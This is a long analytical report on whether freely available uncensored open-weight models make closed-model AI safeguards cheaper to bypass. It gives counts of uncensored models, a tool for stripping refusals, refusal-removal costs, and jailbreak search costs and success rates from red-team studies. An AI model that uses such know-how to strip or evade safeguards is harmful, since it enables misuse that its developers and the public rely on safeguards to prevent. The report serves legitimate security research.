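# How freely available uncensored models change the cost of attacking closed AI safeguards

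## Closed safeguards, uncensored models and the argument that connects them

Claude, GPT and Gemini are closed models, which run on servers controlled by the developer or a partner and which customers reach through an account. The abilities that make such a model useful to a programmer or a chemist also make it useful to a criminal, so developers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and closing the accounts of people who misuse it. Other developers publish models that anyone can download and run. Hobbyists and a few companies have removed the trained refusals from thousands of these, and give away most of the resulting uncensored models.

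The worry is that uncensored models make the filters on closed models cheaper to get around, even though running an uncensored model on a laptop does nothing by itself to filters on someone else's server. A bypass, or jailbreak, gets a closed model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. If bypasses became cheap enough, someone could sell them to people who don't know how they work.

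### Weights, and what publishing them gives away

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly run text through the model, compare its output with the output the developer wants, and adjust the weights slightly. Everything the model can do and everything it has learned to decline are stored in the weights, so anyone who has a copy of them has the model.

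An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, anyone can download, study, change and share these weights, and the developer cannot recall them. Users can change the weights without the original training data by continuing the training on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. People do this for ordinary, useful reasons, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to medical notes, but they can also use it to remove any behavior they dislike, including refusals.

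A model's size limits who can run it. Models with a few billion parameters run on an ordinary laptop, but Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026), who directs Tech Against Terrorism, a group that tracks how terrorists use technology, accepts that K3 is too large for home hardware. Hadley calls this a logistical obstacle, however, because one operator with enough machines could run a copy with its safeguards removed and sell access to others.

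### Trained refusals and the layers around them

Developers train models to refuse. In the most common method, described in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model favour the kind of answer that rates well. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for explosives, the model learns to refuse. Developers also write attacks on their own models and train the models to refuse those too. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, like its ability to use French or do arithmetic, so it is copied along with the weights and can be edited as readily as anything else the model has learned.

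An open-weight model's refusals are also cheap to remove. Hadley cites an experiment that cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about one percent for less than $200. Hadley's own team put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models. Other people had already uncensored two of these, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The remaining models did not refuse reliably either. Across the whole sample, only 57% of responses were full refusals, even though the testers asked each question once and never pressed.

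A closed service can add safeguards beyond the model's training. Anthropic lists four layers for its model Claude Fable 5: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. The classifiers are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. For hacking, Anthropic set them to also block some requests that are probably harmless, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer real attacks. Access controls limit who can send requests. Monitoring happens afterwards and can detect patterns that no single message reveals, such as an account asking for the pieces of one attack over a week. The provider can then ban the account, and the attacker has to obtain another. A provider that learns of a bypass can also fix it for every user at once, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

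A downloaded model comes without these outer layers. When the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it had added request screening and monitoring as well as refusal training. Critics told Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch, that such protections become harder to enforce once other people hold the model. Anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave out the screening. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, and the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They also compared whole systems, so their results don't show how much of Claude's advantage comes from the outer layers and how much from better training.

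Some closed services let customers fine-tune a model through their account, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used this to remove the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. The provider still ran the model, so it could filter it or shut the customer out. No provider has that control over an uncensored model running on private hardware.

### Three acts that are easy to confuse

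Someone can misuse an uncensored model directly, without using a closed model at all. Bengio and colleagues note that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Tighter filters on Claude or Gemini would not stop people from making images with these tools.

An attacker can bypass a closed model's safeguards without an uncensored model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He was not an expert, and investigators at the security firm OALABS learned his name because he had edited his own CV on the server he used for the attacks. He passed his work off as authorised security testing, and in more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.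 Uren concludes only that a model cannot tell a paid tester from an attacker without more context.

The most important case here is an attacker using an uncensored model to help bypass a closed one. For example, a fraudster whose uncensored model is too weak for a task could use it to help prepare an approach to a closed model that is strong enough, then get the answer from the closed model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers the general idea in two sentences. It states that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models. It adds that these weaknesses are harder to find using the closed model alone because its provider is watching. The report presents this as a possibility, and only for similar models.

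People often use evidence about one of these acts as evidence about another. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,643 applications built around uncensored models and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. This finding is about direct misuse, and it would be just as true if bypassing Claude had become ten times harder over the same period.

The best closed models are more capable than the best uncensored ones, and this capability gap gives someone who already has a model that never refuses a reason to bypass a closed model's safeguards. The nearest available measurement of the gap covers open-weight models in general. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that two recent open-weight models did about as well on hacking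 tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Uncensored versions can trail further, since removing refusals sometimes damages a model's other abilities.

### The argument

With the acts separated, the worry about closed safeguards comes down to four premises:

1. Uncensored models are free, plentiful and hard to withdraw.
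2. They lower the cost of bypassing closed models.
3. Sellers can package the resulting bypasses and sell them to people without skill.
4. Packaging lowers the skill an attacker needs and raises the volume of harm.

Therefore closed safeguards lose most of their protective value.

One link in the argument can be wrong while the others are right, and it matters which one is. If there were a thriving trade in bypasses but the sellers didn't use uncensored models, closed safeguards would be just as vulnerable, but deleting every uncensored model on the internet would not help.

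The premise that uncensored models are plentiful and hard to withdraw is the easiest to check, because much of the supply is public. Garcia and colleagues counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which is strong evidence that they are plentiful. Testing whether they are hard to withdraw means checking whether a stranger can still easily find a working copy after a host or an author deletes a model. If deletions do make models scarce, the premise is false. It would also be false for the purposes of the argument if the only readily available uncensored models were too small, or too damaged by the removal of their safeguards, to be useful to an attacker.

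Whether uncensored models lower the cost of a bypass is much harder to settle, because it requires a comparison. The bypass cost is everything an attacker spends, in money, time, skill and lost accounts, per blocked task completed. A fair test would set attackers of equal ability against the same closed model, give some of them an uncensored model, and compare the two groups' bypass costs. The others should still have what any attacker already has, including ordinary open-weight models and public bypasses. If the costs are about the same, the premise is false, however many bypasses both groups find. A low bypass cost alone does not show that uncensored models lowered it. The hacker in Uren's account got his bypass for next to nothing, with no sign of an uncensored model, and when the cost is already that low, an uncensored model can reduce it only slightly.

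Evidence for the claim about packaging would be a commodity service, meaning a standard, priced product that several sellers offer and that buyers can use without the skill behind it. Malware has had such products, including exploit kits, which were rented software that attacked the browsers of people visiting a web page. An advertisement is weak evidence that bypasses have reached this stage. The product has to work, keep working after the developer changes the safeguards, and run on a closed model. The seller may instead have put a brand name on an uncensored model, in which case the customer is paying for direct misuse and not for a bypass. A bypass is worth selling mainly if it is universal, meaning that it works on most harmful requests in a field rather than on a single question. The premise fails if developers close each bypass within days of its going on sale, or ban the accounts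 that the service runs on.

The last premise joins two claims that need separate evidence. Packaging lowers the skill required if people who could not have carried out an attack before now carry one out. If the customers turn out to be experienced criminals saving themselves an afternoon, it has only made crime more convenient. And the volume of harm rises only if victims or losses increase in total, since the same offenders may just have changed tools. Anthropic has drafted a scale for the severity of bypasses that keeps similar matters apart. One score is for how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and another for how little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn it into a working attack. (The remaining two cover how many kinds of task the bypass works on and how easily an attacker could come by it.)

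A worked example in the same draft poses a problem for the argument. In it, a bypassed model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. That would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output scores zero. The score depends on what other tools can do, and uncensored models are among those tools. As they improve, they might give more help with a bypass, but the bypass also adds less to what its buyer could have had for free.

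The conclusion depends heavily on the word "most". The protective value of closed safeguards is the amount by which they reduce harm. All four premises could be true and much of that value could still survive, if the remaining cost deters many buyers or if the provider's records help catch the rest.

One can also argue for the conclusion without relying on bypasses. Uren expects that everyone will be able to run a model as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos on a desktop computer, and thinks governments should put less effort into mandating strong guardrails and more into securing their own and private systems. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, went further at a conference in November 2026, saying that frontier capability was already available to anyone, with no guardrails (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). By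 AISI's measurements, the freely available capability is four to seven months behind the frontier. This shorter argument needs only the premise about supply and a capability gap small enough to ignore. If it is right, people will stop buying bypasses.

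## How many uncensored models there are and why they persist

The count of 3,471 original uncensored models comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which Garcia and colleagues published in September 2026 for the AI security company 10a Labs. They searched Hugging Face for models and GitHub for applications that use them, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. On Hugging Face, they searched for 55 terms that suggest a model is uncensored, some of them in Chinese or Japanese, and checked everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. This produced 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 sorted them and rejected 30% as false hits, leaving the 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 models that blend several others, and 178 datasets. The GitHub search found 1,643 applications.

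Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand or measured its error rate, so the totals are approximate. They are too high if GPT-5 mistook harmless models for uncensored ones, and they leave out models whose uploaders used none of the search terms or chose another site. Even if GPT-5 had misclassified a third of the originals, more than 2,300 would remain, so these possible errors hardly affect the premise that uncensored models are freely available.

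### Why deleting a model rarely removes it

Garcia and colleagues divide the people behind these files into producers and redistributors. A producer removes the refusals from an open-weight model. The result is often too large for an ordinary computer, so a redistributor makes a much smaller copy by storing each weight less precisely, then uploads it under their own name. The researchers found at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one model, and at least 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of the producers did both jobs. There was no sign that the two groups coordinated. Redistributors take whatever is public, and the largest runs a partly automated service with an open request list. That account made 36% of the copies, and the top three accounts made 52%.

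If Hugging Face deletes a producer's account, copies of the producer's models stay up because they belong to other accounts. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but one popular producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies. That is more than nine per model, while other producers' models average fewer than two. An obscure model may have no copies, so it can still disappear if its author's account is deleted.

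The second-largest redistributor's account and models also disappeared from Hugging Face after Garcia and colleagues had collected their data. They state that the 936 copies it had made still exist elsewhere, but don't say how many they found again. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched five other model-sharing sites for the uncensored models they had found on Hugging Face. They found 33% of them, mostly on OpenCSG and ModelScope, where Hugging Face cannot delete them.

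Remaking a deleted model is also easy. The ordinary version of an open-weight model breaks no rule, so hosts keep it up, and anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals again. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, one of the most capable open-weight models. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker found another uncensored GLM-5.3 from the same uploader still on the site. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that hosts can struggle to find offending models at all because they carry so many models.

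### Automation and ease of installation

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how language models work internally. Then a programmer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, released Heretic, a free tool that automates the job. Garcia and colleagues report that producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. In those four and a half months, the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

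Heretic may not explain the whole increase. It accounts for 54% of the originals from early 2026, and the other 46%, about 155 a month, is still well above the old rate. Some of these may be unlabelled Heretic models, since the researchers could not identify the tool behind at least 38% of all originals.

New GitHub applications that use uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth picked up in the middle of 2025, months before Heretic came out. Garcia and colleagues link the growth to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in only 14%. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, is used in 30% of the applications, mainly because it is in Ollama's catalogue.

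The evidence for this explanation is mostly timing. AI coding assistants were also improving in 2025, which made it easier to publish applications of every kind, and the study includes no ordinary applications for comparison. The explanation is still plausible, because a user needs only one good model that installs easily, and another model adds very little when thousands already exist.

### What counts as uncensored

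Lin and colleagues arrived at a much larger total of 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by July 2025. They started with 1,218 models already labelled as uncensored and the same number of censored ones, and mapped which models were derived from which other models and datasets. They then used a program trained on the labelled examples to classify the rest, based on each model's description and the models and datasets it was connected to. For example, a model would probably count as uncensored if it was derived from an uncensored model and trained further on toxic text.

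To check the result, the researchers asked each of 84 models on the list 55 harmful questions. On average, the models answered 69% of them without using a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for a group of censored models. Many models labeled "uncensored" therefore still decline some requests.

Most of the difference between 11,598 and 3,471 comes from copies. Lin and colleagues count compressed copies as models, and these make up almost three quarters of their total. Under the same rules the two studies come out fairly close:

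| What is counted | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to March 2026 | March 2022 to July 2025 |
| All models, copies included | 12,182 | 11,598 |
| Without compressed copies | 4,018 | 2,951 |
| Without compressed copies or blends | 3,471 | about 2,200 |

The periods overlap by only 18 months, so some of the agreement is luck. Other counts fall in between. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj that profiled 8,608 models, and Stokel-Walker reports that more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had a tag suggesting they were uncensored in July 2026.

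It is harder to say whether an uncensored model must once have had refusals. Garcia and colleagues count a model only if somebody intentionally removed its refusals, while Lin and colleagues include any model that lacks safeguards and can therefore produce harmful content. The most popular entry on Lin and colleagues' list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, with almost 20 million downloads. It is a base model, which its developer had trained to continue text but not yet to answer questions or decline them, so it never had refusals to remove.

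Four more of the ten most-downloaded entries are base models of the same kind. Dropping all five barely changes the number of models but removes more than a quarter of the list's roughly 179 million downloads. It also casts doubt on the classification of models derived from them, because the method infers a model's status partly from its parent's.

If the question is what people who remove refusals have added to the supply, deliberate removal is the better test, and downloads of the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 should not count. The case for counting base models is that criminals can use them too. Lin and colleagues cite reports that WormGPT, a chatbot advertised to criminals on underground forums, ran on the base model GPT-J-6B, and a person who wants malware does not care whether refusals were removed or never existed. But base models are bad at following instructions. *TamperBench* (Hossain,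 Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well open-weight models resist tampering, scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied. A Mistral-7B base model scored 0.31, while the version its developer had trained to follow instructions scored 0.64 before any tampering.

### How capable they are and what access costs

Many of the thousands of uncensored models are small, but they are not necessarily too weak to help an attacker. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the entries have between three and eight billion parameters, which suits a laptop. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in its list of findings *Open-weight models* in August 2025 that models that fit on a home graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less.

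The largest open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. That gap in score is about the same as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. They are further behind at hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, six to seven months behind. This is at the upper end of the range that AISI had measured for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

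On individual tasks the gap can be very small. Fasano and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview the same known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%.

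These figures are for ordinary open-weight models, but uncensored versions don't have to be much weaker. Every model that Hossain and colleagues tested could lose most of its refusals while keeping at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Careless removal does far more damage. One model's score fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers removed refusals without trying to preserve it. Neither 10a Labs nor Lin and colleagues tested the general ability of the models they counted, so we don't know how far a typical uncensored model trails the frontier.

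Most people have no machine that could run GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, but they can rent access. AISI priced a long simulated attack on a company network at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. (Those are the developers' own list prices for unmodified models, and DeepSeek's got less far.)

Several companies rent out uncensored models. Venice.ai, which also resells GPT and Claude models, charges $0.20 per million tokens (about 750,000 English words) that customers send to its standard uncensored model. According to Garcia and colleagues, Venice also paid the creator of the Dolphin models to make one for it, which Venice says refuses 2.2% of requests. Redistributors then made 73 copies of that model, so people can run it at home without paying Venice.

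A rival, abliteration.ai, offers an uncensored GLM-5.3 on its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*. A subscription costs $20 a month (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*), though the cheapest plan may not include the largest model. Customers of such services give up some privacy, since they need an account and the company could record what they ask, though abliteration.ai advertises that it retains nothing by default.

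### Whether developers can make refusals stick

If open-weight models' refusals survived tampering, the supply of new uncensored models would stop. Hossain and colleagues tested whether refusals survive in 21 models with up to eight billion parameters. They attacked each model in nine ways, tried up to 40 variations of each attack, and counted an attack as successful only if the model kept most of its general ability. The refusals failed in all 21 models, with worst-case scores for harmful answers above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

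Five of the 21 were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had specially hardened. One of these resisted attack somewhat better than the unprotected original, but hardening had cut its score on the knowledge test from about 0.45 to 0.18, and few people would want to use it. The team also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood a full-strength attack. Results were better against deliberately weakened attacks, with one defence cutting the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but an attacker who has the weights has no reason to weaken the attack. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results to the main experiment, so size alone is unlikely to solve the problem, although the team tested nothing as large as GLM-5.3.

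Developers could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that removing a model's refusals doesn't expose it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, consider this more promising than training a finished model to forget, which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse. Filtering the data seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. It is hard to use against hacking, because attackers need the same strong coding ability that customers pay for. It also doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

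### What people use them for

Removing refusals has ordinary uses. Security testers need working attack code to check a client's defences, and a moderation team may need thousands of realistic abusive messages to train a filter. Abliteration.ai names both groups among its intended customers. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that Heretic "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else.

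Supporters of open-weight models also point out that the models help defenders as well as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, responds that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can. Even the researchers who broke all 21 models' refusals do not want open weights to disappear. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, team member Sirisha Rambhatla calls them essential to AI research and accountability.

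Estimates of how much of the use is malicious vary. Garcia and colleagues put the share at 25% of the GitHub applications. This 10a Labs figure rests on a language model's judgement and covers hacking, fraud and malware, as well as content that exploits the lack of safeguards. Lin and colleagues reported 6% for a smaller sample in August 2025, after two security professionals read through 229 applications and classed 14 as malicious. None of the 14 was a hacking tool; eleven offered sexual or otherwise offensive role-play, including one that imitates Hitler, and three wrote stories of the same sort. The 1,643 GitHub applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) in total, or about seven each, so most are probably personal projects.

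Evidence of serious harm from the newest models is even thinner. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports, citing an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, that by early October 2026 nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights were released. A month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a model on private hardware leaves no record with a provider, so the lack of attributed attacks is only weak evidence of safety. The first premise, that uncensored models are free, plentiful and hard to withdraw, is still true because it concerns supply, which could double again without any additional victims.

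## What a bypass costs and how the cost is measured

Whether uncensored models make closed models cheaper to bypass depends partly on how much a bypass already costs. Published estimates range from $24 to more than $14,000, or from ten minutes of an expert's time to more than seven hours. The estimates differ both because some closed models are far harder to bypass than others and because the studies measured different things.

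### The parts of the cost

The bypass cost has three parts:

cost per completed task = D/u + a + r/s

- D is the cost of finding the bypass, including the finder's time.
- u is the number of tasks the bypass serves before the developer patches it.
- a is the cost, per task, of replacing accounts that the provider bans.
- r is the running cost of one attempt, mainly the provider's fee.
- s is the chance that an attempt works.

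The attacker pays D once, so the cost per task falls with each reuse. Someone who spends $1,000 finding a bypass and uses it for 50 tasks has paid $20 per task. The number of tasks, u, depends on how long the bypass survives and how heavily people use it in that time, including anyone the finder shares it with or sells it to. The developer of an open-weight model can't patch it after release, so u has no upper limit. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, makes this point about DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test*.

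Bans cost the attacker accounts. If a $20 account gets through ten tasks before the provider closes it, a is $2.

The last part depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt works with probability s, the attacker needs 1/s attempts on average, which is about 1.3 if three in four work and about 33 if 3% do. Multiplying by the cost of one attempt gives r/s. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of working, regardless of earlier results. If a model keeps refusing a request after refusing it once, the attacker will need more attempts. Failures may also raise a, because the provider's monitoring can detect a string of refusals.

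The formula counts a task as completed regardless of the answer's quality. But a bypass can make the model's answers worse, and that loss has to be measured separately.

Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a severity scale much like Anthropic's draft, but neither scale's grades measure the cost of a bypass.

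### FAR.AI's search for universal bypasses

The most detailed estimates of D also come from FAR.AI. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four closed models in July. They collected 67 techniques, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 candidate bypasses. They generated 1,000 of the combinations at random, and experts chose the other 500.

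The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. The researchers tried every candidate bypass on eight requests per field. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it succeeded on half of those, on the full set of 72. They called a bypass universal if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the full set in at least one field.

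Testing the 1,000 random candidates revealed 63 universal bypasses for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost per bypass, calculated as the total spent on each model divided by the number of bypasses found, was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The whole random search must therefore have cost roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. Of the 500 candidates the experts put together, 231 were universal on Gemini and 385 (77%) were universal on Grok, compared with about 6% of the random candidates on Grok. The experts found no universal candidates on Claude or GPT either.

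An attacker needs only one bypass, so the average cost over dozens is not quite what they need to know. The average also ignores that a first bypass is harder to find when ten working ones are all versions of a single idea than when they are unrelated. Timm and colleagues therefore separately estimated what one attacker would spend to find a first universal bypass in a given field.

Their imagined attacker takes the candidates in random order and tests each on eight requests. If at least half work, the attacker continues to 103 attempts in total, enough to be reasonably sure that the bypass is universal. The researchers calculate the expected cost by multiplying the price of an attempt, the average number of attempts per candidate, the number of candidates the attacker goes through before one passes, and a correction for near copies.

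Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attempt costs 10 cents and one candidate in 20 survives the quick test. The attacker makes 12.75 attempts per candidate on average (eight for every candidate and another 95 for one in 20), which costs about $1.28. If one candidate in 100 is universal and none are near copies, finding it costs about $128. The real estimates were:

| Field | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
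|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Hacking | $206 | $581 |
| Biological weapons | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

An attacker who skipped the quick test and ran every candidate through all 103 attempts would spend far more. Excluding biology, the cost would range from $719 to $954 on Grok and from about $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini.

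Both methods put the four models in the same order, but they rank the fields differently. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists hacking as Grok's weakest field, at an average of $24 per bypass. In the second estimate, hacking is the most expensive field to bypass on Grok apart from biology. One possible reason is that many of the hacking bypasses were near copies of each other. The announcement also describes the $58 bypass as working in every field, but by the researchers' definition it has to work in only one, and they found no universal bypass for biology on Grok.

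### Where the $14,000 comes from

When a search finds no bypass, the researchers can't calculate an average cost per bypass, because they would be dividing by zero. But if none of 1,000 randomly chosen candidates works, they can be 95% confident that at most about three in every 1,000 would. They therefore calculate the cost as if three had worked, which gives $14,200. If a universal bypass exists, an attacker using this method should have to spend at least that much on average to find one, though a lucky attacker could spend less.

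The bound depends on how many candidates the team tried as well as on how hard the model is to bypass. If the team had tried twice as many and still found nothing, the bound would be about twice as high for the same models. The bound is $14,200 for all twelve combinations of model and field in which nothing worked, including biology on Grok and Gemini, so it can't show whether Claude is harder to bypass than Grok on biological weapons.

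All of these figures cover only the fees for using the models, not wages, lost accounts or the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so the true D is higher for anyone starting from nothing. Timm and colleagues accept this and use the figures for such attackers to compare models, not as absolute prices. FAR.AI adds in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the dollar amounts show how hard a bypass is to find, not its market price.

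The number of bypasses is probably too low. An automated grader decided whether each attack had succeeded. When the team compared a version of the grader with human judgements on 600 responses, it missed about 24% of the real successes and wrongly passed about 2% of the failures. However, neither the grader nor the researchers checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so an answer that was specific and relevant but wrong could count as a success.

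### Attacks that adapt, and experts' hours

Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, in which a person or program sees the model's reply and adjusts the next attempt. They describe these attacks as powerful but often more complex and expensive. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

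The omission could matter a great deal for some models. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 closed models with single-message attacks and then with attacks over several turns. The success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4, and from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5. If those rates held for repeated tries, an attacker would need about four conversations with GPT-5.4 instead of 36 single messages, although each conversation costs more. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose by more than 54 percentage points, while three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than the single messages.

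Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, one of the attacks that FAR.AI excluded. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, regard this automated attack as the strongest known universal bypass of safeguards in actual use. They tried it on 25 harmful biology questions with three Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.6, and it got past Anthropic's filter 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. They did not test Claude Fable 5, so their result doesn't contradict FAR.AI's, but it is a good reason not to treat "over $14,200" as the price of bypassing Claude whatever the method.

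Another way to measure D is in hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two leading models released six months apart. For each model, an expert looked for a universal bypass that would get answers about biological misuse. This took ten minutes for the first model, because a publicly known weakness worked on it, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new bypass. At an assumed $200 an hour, the expert's time would cost about $33 for the first and $1,400 for the second.

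The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer, so D is higher than either figure for most people, though it is lower for many subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers (Davies, 2025), puts the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found that models answered some malicious requests without a bypass, which makes D zero in those cases.

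By the time of the report, the institute had found universal bypasses in every system it had tested. It also found little sign that more capable models are harder to bypass. In a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort the developer makes, and Timm and colleagues likewise credit the best results in their test to more than a year of work on layered defences. If so, a developer that neglects its safeguards can release a more capable model that is no harder to bypass than the old one.

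Seven hours of an expert's time is worth $1,400, about a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200. The institute's models were at least nine months older than FAR.AI's, and the experts could adapt their attacks to what they saw. Both differences probably contribute to the gap, but we can't tell how much each contributes without a test of adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Success rates on newer models

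For models released after FAR.AI's tests, most public figures are success rates, which are relevant to s. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, estimates the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November 2026, the estimate is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the estimates are 5.7% and 6.2%.

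An attacker who wants a single answer can succeed at odds like these without finding a universal bypass. At a 1.4% success rate, it takes about 71 attempts on average. At an assumed 15 cents each, the fees would be less than $11. The 70 refusals would be a bigger problem than the fees, because any of them might lead the provider to close the account. According to Davies, a serious project also takes many exchanges with the model, so a single answer is rarely enough to complete one.

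These rates are averages over people of very different ability. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke through 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Breaking a model themselves took more effort than the rest were willing to make, though thousands of them had entered solely to do it.

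The rates also depend heavily on which attacks the testers choose. 0DIN's *LLM rankings* show how many previously validated attacks still work on each model. On GPT-5.4, 492 of 1,385 worked (36%), whereas Cisco's single-message attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank the same model as the fourth most resistant. All three companies sell or promote security work, but their figures can differ this much without exaggeration, because attacks that have worked before are a harder test than a general sample.

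The 0DIN figure also gives some indication of how well developers patch known attacks. If more than a third of these attacks still work, many bypasses remain usable after they are discovered. But the figure alone doesn't show how long ago the attacks were reported, or whether they still work in an ordinary chat account with all its filters.

F5 ranks Grok 4.7 third and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to bypass in FAR.AI's tests, so its developer, xAI, may have improved the safeguards since July. Grok may also resist F5's attacks better than FAR.AI's. Repeating FAR.AI's search on Grok 4.7 would show whether the safeguards improved.

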